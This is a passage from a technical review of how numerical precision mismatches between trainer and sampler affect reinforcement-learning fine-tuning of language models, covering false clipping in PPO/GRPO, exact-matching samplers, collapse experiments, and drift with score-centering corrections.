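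Guan and colleagues argue that no single threshold can suit both factors. A limit on learning should depend on the sign of the advantage, since it is meant to stop a token's probability from moving too far in the rewarded direction. A filter for numerical errors should treat errors in both directions alike and usually needs to be stricter. Applying that stricter limit to the full ratio would also slow learning.

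### Which tokens bypass clips

The formula for the mismatch ratio from the section on log-probabilities, $p/q-1=(1-p)(e^\varepsilon-1)$, gives the difference in log-odds at which a token crosses each limit.

| Trainer's probability $p$ | Difference $\varepsilon$ that takes the ratio above 1.2 | Difference $\varepsilon$ that takes it below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.18 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | +0.34 | −0.51 |
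| 0.9 | +1.10 | Impossible |
| 0.99 | +3.04 | Impossible |

When $p$ is above 0.8, the ratio $p/q$ cannot fall below the lower limit of 0.8, because $q$ is at most 1 and $p/q$ is therefore at least $p$. False clipping mostly affects tokens the model is uncertain about, which are also the ones it has the most to learn from.

For rare tokens, the problem may be worse than the table implies. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) models the difference between the two programs' probabilities as an error with variance proportional to $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $p$ gives a typical relative error proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If $\varepsilon$ instead has the same typical size at every confidence level, as Yu and colleagues found for tokens with probabilities above about 0.3, the relative error levels off. Both error models predict little clipping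 of nearly certain tokens.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* calculated how often the mismatch ratio differed from 1 by more than a given amount for the first token of the answers to 500 questions. The trainer used FP32, and the two programs' weights differed only by rounding.

| Sampler | Off by more than 0.05 | Off by more than 0.10 | Off by more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | At most 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
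| BF16 | 11.5–12.8% | 2.9–3.9% | 0.2–0.3% |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 34.7% | Not given here | 10.7% |

The paper concludes that with 8-bit weights, PPO would clip about one token in ten on its first step. The true fraction is probably about half that. PPO applies only the upper limit when the advantage is positive and only the lower limit when it is negative, so if the sign of the error is unrelated to the sign of the advantage, about half of the tokens outside the limits keep their gradient.

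The average mismatch ratio doesn't help detect the problem, because over the sampler's own tokens it is $\sum_v q_v\,(p_v/q_v)=1$ however large the discrepancy is. A training log should include the share of tokens whose ratios fall outside the limits, preferably measured on the first update of a batch.

Storing log-probabilities in a 16-bit format can distort clipping even with recomputation. For log-probabilities between −8 and −16, BF16 rounding can change each one by up to 0.031, and the ratio of two of them by up to 6%. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that these errors raise the ratio on average, because exponentiating symmetric errors makes the upward ones larger than the downward ones. In its measurements, tokens reached the upper clipping limit more often and the lower limit less often than in full precision. This holds back increases in the probability of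 rare but useful tokens. Computing and storing the log-probabilities in FP32 fixes the problem and does not require running the whole model in FP32.

### The TRL experiment

Hugging Face found a case of false clipping while testing an asynchronous version of GRPO for its TRL library. The test trained Qwen3-0.6B with a reward equal to minus the length of its response, so the best policy was to emit the end-of-sequence token immediately. vLLM generated the responses, and the trainer used vLLM's recorded log-probabilities for the denominator of the importance ratio.

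The experiments varied the learning rate and the formats of the trainer's weights, the trainer's matrix products and the sampler. In the table, "autocast" means the trainer converts the inputs of its matrix products to a 16-bit format but keeps its weights in the format listed.

| Trainer's weights | Autocast | Sampler | Learning rate | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
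| FP32 | Off | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP32 | Off | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | Off | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the trainer's precision, and the run with the more precise trainer failed. Raising the sampler to FP32 as well, as in the third row, solved the problem. Increasing precision on only one side can therefore hurt training. TRL's ordinary synchronous trainer showed the same pattern, so asynchronous generation was not the cause.

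Hugging Face's summary of the table says that training fails when the two programs use different effective precisions and the learning rate is too low to overcome the difference. The fifth row is an exception, because training failed even though both programs used BF16. Hugging Face treats this as a separate failure, in which small updates do not change the BF16 weights.

### Separating the precision gap from learning

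To find out what went wrong in the second row, Hugging Face added an extra forward pass in BF16 at the current weights. Let $W_k$ be the trainer's current weights and $W_j$ the older ones that the sampler used. The log-ratio then splits into

$$\underbrace{\log p^{\text{BF16}}_{W_k}-\log q^{\text{BF16}}_{W_j}}_{\alpha:\ \text{BF16-aligned part}}+\underbrace{\log p^{\text{FP32}}_{W_k}-\log p^{\text{BF16}}_{W_k}}_{\beta:\ \text{precision gap}}.$$

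Hugging Face's split differs slightly from the split into policy lag and numerical discrepancy, which compares the trainer with the sampler at the old weights. An asynchronous trainer may no longer have those weights. Hugging Face instead changes the format first, at the current weights, and puts everything else into $\alpha$, including real policy changes and differences between vLLM's code and the trainer's. In the run with BF16 autocast, $\beta$ was exactly zero at every step only because the trainer did the same calculation twice, so this result does not show that the trainer and vLLM agreed.

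The average FP32–BF16 difference of 0.076 given earlier is the average size of $\beta$ in the failing run. For the most extreme token, the difference was 3.05, a ratio of about 21. On average, $\alpha$ was about three times as large as $\beta$ in size, but $\beta$ was larger in the first three steps, so most of the apparent policy change that the clip acted on in those steps was rounding error.

| | BF16 autocast | FP32 throughout the trainer |
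|---|---|---|
| Tokens clipped at step 3 | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Tokens clipped, average over the run | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| Average change in a token's BF16 log-probability per step | 0.0156 | 0.0167 |
| Part of that change in the direction of the advantage | +0.00128 | +0.00023 |
| Reward during training | Rose from −109 to −20 | Stayed between −101 and −96 |

The last three rows suggest why the run failed. The optimizer changed the BF16 model by about the same amount per step in both runs, but in the failing run the changes for good and bad tokens nearly cancelled out. The sampler therefore kept producing long responses, and each new batch had the same problem as the last. A poor step does not make the next batch worse when training on a fixed dataset.

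### Testing whether the clip is the cause

A precision gap could also do harm by multiplying each advantage by $e^\beta$, which gives tokens the wrong weights, or by changing the gradient of the log-probability. Hugging Face tested these explanations by changing the loss while keeping the FP32 trainer, the BF16 sampler and the learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

| Change to the loss | Precision gap in the ratio? | Can the clip remove a gradient? | Converged? |
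|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio computed from the extra BF16 pass | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio set to 1 | No | No | Yes |
| $\epsilon$ raised from 0.2 to 10 | Yes | Practically never | Yes |
| Clipped ratio used only as a fixed weight on the log-probability | Yes | No | Yes |

All four modified runs still computed their gradients in FP32, which rules out the FP32 gradient as the cause. The run with $\epsilon=10$ is the most informative because it changed only the clip and left the precision gap in both the ratio and the gradient. Its reward over the last five steps was between −23 and −44, about the same as with BF16 autocast. With the original clip, the reward was between −92 and −118. On this task, then, wrong importance weights alone did little harm, and the failure required both the precision gap and the clip.

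Hugging Face also reports that the gradient's cosine similarity to the correct gradient stayed above 0.95 without the clip but fell to about 0.55 with it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two figures were measured against different reference gradients. The second reference was a REINFORCE gradient with no importance ratio, so part of the drop may come from legitimate weighting and clipping.

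The early clipping figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate diagnostic run of the failing configuration, the precision gap changed the ratio by more than 10% for only 1.7% of tokens at the start and 13.3% at step 10, so far fewer than 13.5% of tokens should have crossed a 20% limit at step 3. Hugging Face's estimate that the gap pushes 18% of tokens outside the limits later in training also counts tokens beyond either limit, regardless of the advantage. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the experiment with $\epsilon=10$ does not depend on these numbers.

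*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports a ratio error above 10% on 2.9–3.9% of tokens for Qwen2.5-7B with a BF16 sampler. The share was similar at the start of Hugging Face's diagnostic run, but it reached 25.9% by step 50 as the master weights moved away from their BF16 copies. Most of the gap therefore built up during training, and a test with newly loaded weights would have missed it.

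Hugging Face recommends FP16 in both programs where the hardware and software support it. Otherwise, it recommends FP32 master weights with BF16 autocast and a BF16 sampler, which is its default advice. If neither is possible, the extra BF16 pass gives a clean ratio but adds one forward pass per step. Disabling the clip adds no computation, but it removes the clip's protection against large policy changes. With the ratio set to 1, the KL divergence from the sampler's policy peaked at 8.5, compared with 1.5 for the run that used the BF16 ratio.

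### Evidence from a harder task

The TRL task has a single correct behavior and a reward that differs between almost any two responses, so its results might not carry over to reasoning tasks, where a run without a working clip could go wrong in other ways. The failing run also lasted only 100 steps. The model may have been learning very slowly rather than not at all, since its updates still helped slightly on average and the same configuration worked at a learning rate ten times higher.

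Wang and Wang (2026), in *Draw Once*, compared two ways of rounding the sampler's weights to 8-bit precision while training Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on logic puzzles. One method rounded each weight up or down at random every time the trainer sent a new copy. The other drew a random rounding threshold for each weight once and kept it, so a weight changed in the copy only when training moved it past its threshold. The sampler was one copy behind the trainer, and the importance ratio compared the two copies. The first method therefore added noise to the ratio even when the underlying weights had barely changed.

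The following figures are average accuracies over training on puzzles the model had not seen, from one run each.

| Loss | New random rounding each time | Same thresholds throughout |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clip, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Policy gradient without a ratio | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Importance weights capped at 2 | 55.0% | 58.5% |

The noise reduced performance by 27 percentage points with the clip and by about 4 without it. Averaged over three runs, the clip removed the gradient for 6.33% of tokens with fresh rounding and 0.05% with fixed thresholds. These results support Hugging Face's explanation on a task where the model has to find correct answers.

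Wang and Wang also show that clipping pulls the policy toward the sampler, in addition to discarding data. If a token's ratio is above 1.2, the trainer gives it a higher probability than the sampler did. Such a token gets no gradient when its advantage is positive, but training lowers its probability when its advantage is negative. Averaged over both signs, clipping therefore lowers the probability of these tokens. By the same argument, it raises the probability of tokens with ratios below 0.8. This pull is intended when the ratio reflects real learning, but when the ratio reflects rounding noise, it moves the policy toward one random copy of itself at one step and toward another at the next.

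Widening the clipping limits from 0.2 to 0.4 should have preserved the gradients of many tokens, but accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 34.4%, which a simple count of lost gradients does not explain. Perhaps the most extreme ratios caused most of the loss in accuracy. When a token has a negative advantage and a large ratio, the loss does not clip it and multiplies its gradient by the full ratio. Neither of the other two losses allows such large weights, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the missing gradients. Hugging Face's run with $\epsilon=10$ allowed large weights and still converged, but on a much easier task.

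False clipping cannot explain every failure linked to numerical discrepancy, because it requires a ratio that contains the discrepancy and a loss that clips that ratio. REINFORCE has neither, yet *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that REINFORCE runs collapsed with vLLM as the sampler and remained stable when the sampler reproduced the trainer's log-probabilities exactly. Matching the number formats, as Hugging Face recommends, does not remove the differences in code and order of addition between the sampler and the trainer.

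## Whether numerical discrepancy alone makes training collapse

A training run collapses when its reward drops sharply and does not recover. The cause is often hard to find because a collapsing run may have stale samples, too high a learning rate, a faulty reward or a software bug as well as a numerical discrepancy.

Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training collapses for which low precision was the obvious possible cause. The team trained an adapter on a 744-billion-parameter model, stored mostly in 4 bits, to play Super Mario Bros. One early collapse came from a loading bug. The optimizer had copied its master weights before the program loaded the adapter, so the first update overwrote part of the adapter with zeros. A later collapse continued despite every standard remedy the team tried, and stopped only when the team removed a regularization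 term from the loss.

Measuring the mismatch during a failing run does not show whether it caused the failure either. In the mathematics runs of *Beyond Precision* (2026), the gap between trainer and sampler began to grow around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. The gap may have caused the collapse, but the collapse may also have widened the gap, because a policy that is breaking down writes more unlikely tokens, and the trainer and sampler disagree most on those. *LongCat-Next* reports a rise in extreme gaps alongside larger gradients, which is ambiguous in the same way. *Beyond Precision* also found that smaller weight updates suppressed the gap, so its size depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the number format.

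### A sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit

A cleaner test removes the numerical discrepancy and keeps the rest of the run the same. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* does this with VeXact, a sampler whose log-probabilities match the FSDP trainer's bit for bit.

VeXact first removes the differences in code between the sampler and the trainer by running both on the same Hugging Face model implementation and the same GPU routines. vLLM, by contrast, has its own versions optimized for generation. VeXact then fixes the order of addition, which otherwise varies with the batch size and, in some routines, with the order in which parallel threads finish. For normalization, matrix products and expert layers, it uses batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that split each sum the same way whatever else is in the batch. It also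 turns off an attention optimization that splits the KV cache into pieces.

The mismatch ratio is then exactly 1 for every token. Comparing VeXact with vLLM therefore tests the entire numerical discrepancy but does not separate rounding from other differences between the programs. Marek and Ryabinin point out that independently written engines can contain hard-to-detect bugs that change their outputs slightly. If vLLM had such a bug, switching to VeXact would remove its effect too.

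### REINFORCE with and without the discrepancy

The first experiments use REINFORCE with one update per batch, so the sampler always has the trainer's current weights and there is no policy lag. The loss has no importance ratio to clip. The larger experiment trains Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and tests it on problems from AIME 2024, a US high-school competition.

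| Run | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. With the dense Qwen3-1.7B, rewards and gradients were also unstable under vLLM and much steadier under VeXact. Mixture-of-experts routing can make the discrepancy larger, but the dense result shows that training can become unstable without such routing.

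These runs show that training can collapse without stale samples or clipping, and that removing the discrepancy can prevent it. They do not show that a discrepancy of this size would make every run collapse. The learning rate, data and response length were the same for both samplers, and the vLLM run might not have collapsed with other settings. *Beyond Precision* found that smaller updates suppress the mismatch, which makes this plausible.

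### GRPO with recomputation and bypass

GRPO complicates the comparison because it usually takes several updates per batch. In the VeXact paper, Qwen3-1.7B was updated four times per batch, so the importance ratio reflected real policy changes as well as numerical discrepancy. The vLLM runs used either recomputation or bypass.

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610 and was near zero after step 1,665 |
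| vLLM with bypass | Fell to about 0.4 but not to zero |

False clipping may have contributed to the failure with bypass, but it cannot explain the failure with recomputation, because the ratio there does not contain the discrepancy. Recomputation is instead flawed because it omits the mismatch ratio that should weight each token.

The paper repeated the GRPO comparison with two more random seeds, with a Llama 3.2 model of about 1 billion parameters, and with a second set of mathematics problems. VeXact was more stable each time, so the small-model results are probably not due to an unlucky seed. The 30-billion-parameter comparison has no such repeats.

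### Signs of trouble before the collapse

The usual KL estimates, $k_1$ and $k_3$, here compare the current policy with the old policy rather than with the reference model. Under recomputation, both stayed nearly flat and close to the VeXact values for the first 700 steps, even though the reward had already fallen by about half. With bypass, both rose noticeably.

The recomputed ratio does not include the sampler's error, so a flat curve shows only that the trainer has stayed close to its own earlier policy. Detecting the discrepancy requires comparing the trainer's old log-probabilities with the sampler's. Recomputation already produces the trainer's, so the training program only needs to keep the sampler's.

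The loss was more informative. For a token that the clip leaves alone, the paper defines

$$C(r)=-(r-1)A,$$

where $r$ is the PPO ratio and $A$ the advantage. This has the same gradient as the usual loss $-rA$ but equals zero at $r=1$, which makes small shifts easier to see. The paper computed $C$ twice for each token, once with the trainer's old probability in the denominator of $r$ and once with the sampler's.

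The two versions coincided under VeXact. With vLLM, the version based on the sampler's probability stayed near zero, while the version based on the trainer's probability shifted upward more for negative advantages than for positive ones.

The sign of the shift can be traced to the mismatch ratio $m=p_{\text{old}}/q_{\text{old}}$. Since $r_{\text{sampler}}=m\,r_{\text{trainer}}$,

$$C(r_{\text{trainer}})-C(r_{\text{sampler}})=A\,r_{\text{trainer}}\,(m-1).$$

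When $A$ is negative, an upward shift means $m$ tends to be below 1, so the trainer assigned these tokens lower probabilities than the sampler did. This fits the LongCat team's finding that tokens whose probability the sampler overestimates can spoil a response. Without the factor $m$, recomputation penalizes such tokens too strongly. The error is related to the advantage, so it would not average out over a batch as unrelated noise would. The measurement does not show how much of the later collapse this bias caused.

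Bypass has the correct denominator, but its gradient still comes from the trainer. The paper argues that an update can therefore improve the trainer's probabilities without improving the sampler's behavior. It tests this by training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and recalculating the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update. In the first ten steps, 17.3% of the token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

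The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps most of them will usually move some the wrong way even in exact arithmetic. In Hugging Face's successful run on the length task, the net movement in the direction of the advantage was only about 8% of the average change in a token's log-probability, so almost half of the movement, measured by size, went the wrong way. The two experiments used different tasks and may have counted changes differently. The 17.3% is evidence that the discrepancy misdirects updates, but it is not a rate to expect in other runs.

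### Other comparisons with exact matching

Other teams have trained with and without matched numerics. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* pairs the vLLM sampler with TorchTitan, a trainer for PyTorch models, and makes their calculations identical. Fireworks AI, which sells training infrastructure, compares its own exact system with a mismatched one. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes nearly exact matching between vLLM and the Megatron trainer.

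| Source | Model and task | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K, 100 steps | Lower reward, no collapse reported | Higher reward, reached in fewer steps |
| Fireworks AI | GLM-5.2, Countdown | Reward fell from about 0.9 to below 0.2 around step 20 | Reward stayed healthy |
| Jiang | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, competition mathematics, 50 steps | Similar reward | No meaningful improvement |

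The Fireworks result is the most dramatic, but it comes from a company advertising its product, and the mismatch was large. The KL divergence between trainer and sampler was about 0.013, roughly twelve times the 0.0011 per token that Yang and colleagues measured between two ways of running a small dense model in BF16. Importance sampling and clipping also discarded about 45% of the tokens in each batch, so the collapse could have come from the discrepancy, the loss of training data, or both.

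Jiang's result is the clearest null finding among these comparisons, but 50 steps may have been too few to show a collapse. The vLLM run with the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B was still improving at step 50 and declined only after step 280.

### How much discrepancy a run can tolerate

Marek and Ryabinin present a more serious challenge. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 800 steps with an 8-bit sampler and a BF16 trainer. A plain policy gradient with no correction remained stable and reached 58% training accuracy, about the same as the corrected runs. This run lasted well past the point where the vLLM run in the VeXact paper failed, even though an 8-bit sampler might be expected to differ from the trainer more than ordinary vLLM does.

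Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Marek and Ryabinin used their own sampler, different mathematics problems and short responses, while the VeXact experiment allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the size of the discrepancy alone does not predict whether or when a run will collapse.

Within a single setup, a larger discrepancy brings collapse sooner. When Marek and Ryabinin stored the sampler's KV cache in 4 bits, the plain policy gradient collapsed within 200 steps. They also added a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights in Qwen3-0.6B, at three increasing sizes. One correction method failed at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the offset grew. Another did not fail with the smallest offset but failed at about steps 180 and 40 with the larger two.

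Marek and Ryabinin infer that mild discrepancies also destabilize training, but over more steps, because they create a small bias, called drift, that accumulates. The late failures in the VeXact paper, which occurred without any deliberately added error, are consistent with this. Their inference is still an extrapolation from severe mismatches, which they studied because enough long runs with mild ones would have been too expensive. The drift from a sufficiently small discrepancy might never outweigh the learning signal.

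A numerical discrepancy can also reduce how much a model learns without making training collapse. In Li and colleagues' Countdown runs where the 8-bit sampler received new weights after every step, the model trained with the uncorrected policy gradient went from solving 8.2% of test problems to 26.4% after 40 steps, while the model trained with a BF16 sampler went from 8.2% to 46.5%. The discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout. The first model's KL divergence from the second was 1.6 times the noise floor at step 20 and 13 times at step 40, so a check halfway through the run would have missed most of the damage.

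Stable low-precision runs are weaker evidence that numerical discrepancy is harmless when they correct for it. In verl's documentation, runs with 8-bit sampling track runs with BF16 sampling when both use corrected token weights, and *FP8-RL* also relies on such weights. verl's developers found they needed the correction even with a BF16 sampler.

### The divergence in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports similar trouble in training a production mixture-of-experts model that uses 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters per token. Early in development, small numerical discrepancies between the trainer and the sampler sometimes accumulated until a run diverged.

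Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often did not help, because the instability was already in the weights many steps earlier. The team instead fine-tuned an earlier pretrained checkpoint on responses from the failed run and restarted reinforcement learning from there. This kept much of what the model had learned but not the damaged weights.

Marek and Ryabinin cite this case as an example of training that diverged despite BF16 sampling and efforts to minimize the mismatch. Microsoft AI, however, reports that the divergences occurred before it introduced its main stability measures, which included using BF16 in both programs and making the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts. Collapses became less frequent as the team improved both its infrastructure and its algorithm, so the report does not show how much the numerical fixes contributed.

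The system was also asynchronous. The trainer took five gradient steps between sampler updates and accepted responses from weights up to 40 gradient steps old. The sampler created another mismatch by drawing only from the most likely tokens, which together held 97% of the probability. When the trainer included the excluded tokens in its calculation, training could diverge within a few steps. MAI-Thinking-1 shows that engineers of a large system considered numerical discrepancy a serious cause of failure, but because these other mismatches were present, it does not isolate that cause as VeXact does.

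### Tasks that the controlled tests leave out

The controlled comparisons use competition mathematics, school mathematics and number puzzles, where a program can check the final answer. The VeXact paper focuses on mathematics and leaves coding and other tasks to future work. Microsoft AI's training also covered coding agents, helpfulness and safety, but did not include a matched run without numerical discrepancy.

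Conversational training with a learned reward model is a particularly important gap in the evidence on KL-regularized fine-tuning. In mathematics, a damaged policy gives more wrong answers, so its reward falls. But a learned reward model can overrate unusual text, so a policy could get worse while its reward stays high. Repeating the exact-matching experiment in that setting would require checking response quality separately as well as tracking reward.

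## How a small bias accumulates over training

Marek and Ryabinin argue that part of the error a small discrepancy adds to each update is systematic, so it accumulates over hundreds of updates, whereas random errors would largely cancel. The systematic part pulls the trainer toward the sampler, but the sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, so the gap between them never closes.

### Drift

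The argument starts from the score, the gradient of a token's log-probability, $s_v=\nabla_\theta\log p_v$. Averaged over the trainer's own distribution, the score is zero:

$$\sum_v p_v\,\nabla_\theta\log p_v=\sum_v\nabla_\theta\,p_v=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

For this reason a reward that is the same for every response should teach the model nothing. But the sampler draws the tokens, and under its distribution the average score $\bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v$ is generally not zero. At any position in a response, given the text before it, the average update then has two parts:

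$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}},$$

where $R$ is the reward or advantage. The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it is present even when every response earns the same.

The average score $\bar s$ equals $-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Drift therefore moves the trainer toward the sampler where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. The positive case resembles distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs.

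An example with two tokens, A and B, shows the effect. Let the only weight be the log-odds of A, and let $p$ and $q$ be the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities for A. The score is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. If every response earns a reward of 1, the average update is

$$q(1-p)+(1-q)(-p)=q-p.$$

With $p=0.50$ and $q=0.52$, the update is 0.02 instead of zero. Here the two programs differ by 0.08 in log-odds, slightly less than the standard deviation of 0.10 that Yu and colleagues measured for a dense model in BF16.

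If the sampler never changed, the trainer's probability for A would reach 0.52 and stop. But if the sampler receives the trainer's weights after every step and always ends up 0.08 higher in log-odds, it is at 0.54 by the time the trainer reaches 0.52. With a learning rate of 1, the trainer's probability for A passes 0.9 after about 170 steps, even though A and B earn the same reward.

The example assumes that the discrepancy always favors the same token. Errors that favor A in one batch and B in the next would mostly cancel out. Rounding errors caused by the order of addition vary with the batch, so they should cause less drift than errors from quantized weights or from code that always rounds in the same place.

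Drift would also explain why supervised fine-tuning can work with text from a completely different model. That teacher's output distribution is much further from the trainer's than any sampler's is, but it doesn't change during training.

### Why group-centered rewards do not remove drift

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages for each prompt average zero. Drift still arises at individual positions, because the expected advantage there depends on the text so far and can be nonzero.

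Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Half the responses begin with a correct step and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half begin with a mistake and succeed 20% of the time. The mean reward is zero, but the expected advantage is +0.6 after the correct step and −0.6 after the mistake. If the model later chooses between two interchangeable words, with $p=0.50$ and $q=0.52$ as before, the drift is +0.012 in responses that began correctly and −0.012 in those that began with a mistake. The two drifts cancel only to the extent that the discrepancy is the same in both contexts and moves the weights in the same way.

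Group centering makes drift smaller. With uncentered rewards of 1 and 0, the drifts in the same example would be +0.016 and +0.004, both in the same direction.

Marek and Ryabinin point out that a baseline equal to the expected reward at each position would remove drift on average. PPO's second network tries to estimate this expected reward.

### Score centering

Their own correction, score centering, subtracts the average score under the sampler from the score of each sampled token. The average update becomes

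$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[R\,(s-\bar s)\right]=\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s),$$

which is the signal alone. In the two-token example, the scores change from $1-p$ and $-p$ to $1-q$ and $-q$, and these average zero when the sampler draws A with probability $q$. If the sampler and trainer agree, the correction is zero.

Weighting each token by $p/q$ would also remove drift exactly, but the weights can be very large for rare tokens, and capping them restores some of the drift. Score centering avoids these extreme weights because it subtracts the same amount whichever token the sampler draws. However, it still measures the covariance under the sampler's distribution instead of the trainer's, which matters more as the two distributions diverge.

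Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a Qwen3 model and a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, storing these would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens, $H$, and assume that the rest of its distribution is proportional to the trainer's. Because the trainer's scores average zero over the whole vocabulary, the sum then needs only the stored tokens:

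$$\bar s\approx\sum_{v\in H}(q_v-\rho\,p_v)\,s_v,$$

where $\rho$ is the sampler's total probability outside $H$ divided by the trainer's.

Li and colleagues found that recording the 128 log-probabilities added less than 1% to the running time in their own sampler but roughly doubled generation time in vLLM. With vLLM, a full training step took 62 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for importance sampling.

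Practitioners have begun to adopt score centering. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating agents, combines it with a filter for extreme importance ratios. Its sampler uses FP8 weights and can be up to four updates behind the trainer. The system does not use score centering for a smaller model that samples in BF16.

### Testing the drift explanation

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed set of responses, the policy gradient is the same as the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a different reward scheme and updates the sampler. To find out which of these differences makes it fragile, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with a deliberate offset in the sampler's weights. They tested three reward schemes, each offline, where the sampler never changes, and online, where it is updated along with the trainer.

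Only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training offline, but online they were the least stable and group-centered rewards were the most stable. The other offline runs probably failed because negative rewards can keep pushing a token's log-probability down without limit, whereas online the sampler soon stops producing tokens that have become unlikely. The online result is consistent with drift causing instability, because rewards of 1 and 0 produce the most drift. But uncentered rewards also make the gradient noisier, so this comparison alone does not show that drift was the cause.

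Training with score centering is a more direct test. In the Qwen3-0.6B runs with three sizes of weight offset, only score centering, with or without importance weights, remained stable at the largest. The following training accuracies are for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics after 800 steps. Truncated importance sampling weights each token by $p/q$, capped at 2.

| Sampler | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
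|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| FP8 with a 4-bit KV cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| INT8 with a 4-bit KV cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The two corrections differ clearly only in the last row, where the sampler was already badly damaged. *Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated that setting and found that the 4-bit cache, which lacks the usual safeguards against rounding error, reduced the base model's accuracy from 37% to 4% before any training.

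These experiments show that removing drift can prevent collapse when the mismatch is severe and responses are short (at most 1,024 tokens in the 30B runs).

### Constant discrepancy and growing policy lag

Li and colleagues ask whether numerical discrepancy and policy lag accumulate in the same way. They measure the effect of each in multiples of the noise floor, which is the KL divergence between independent on-policy runs.

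Three models were trained on-policy, with a BF16 sampler that received new weights after every step. Three more were trained with each correction method, and each one's KL divergence from its on-policy counterpart was measured on a fixed set of texts. These distances are scaled so that an average near 1 means the mismatch has changed the model no more than ordinary randomness does.

The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown after 40 steps. The quantized sampler used 8-bit numbers and received new weights after every step. The stale sampler used BF16 but kept its initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of the test problems before training.

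| Correction | Quantized: distance | Quantized: accuracy | Stale: distance | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |
| On-policy training | 1 | 46.5% | 1 | 46.5% |

Score centering was enough for the quantized sampler but not for the stale one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical discrepancy staying nearly constant throughout training while policy lag grew about a hundredfold.

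Policy lag grows because the trainer's own updates create it. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights since the sampler last received them, a token's log-probability has changed by about $\Delta\cdot s$. Lag biases the next update, the bias becomes part of $\Delta$, and the larger $\Delta$ increases the lag. With learning rate $\eta$ and on-policy gradient $g_k$, this gives

$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta M)\,\Delta_k+\eta\,g_k,$$

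where $I$ is the identity matrix and the matrix $M$ describes the bias that remains after correction. Along directions in which $M$ is negative, each step multiplies the existing error by more than 1 until the sampler receives new weights. Numerical discrepancy does not depend on $\Delta$, so it has no such loop.

Score centering leaves part of the loop in place. If a token has a below-average advantage, training makes it less likely, but the stale sampler keeps drawing it at the old rate. Score centering gives these samples full weight, so training keeps lowering the token's probability. Importance sampling reduces their weight as $p/q$ falls. After 20 steps of score centering, the average lag was −0.66 nats for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 for those with positive ones, while importance sampling showed no such difference.

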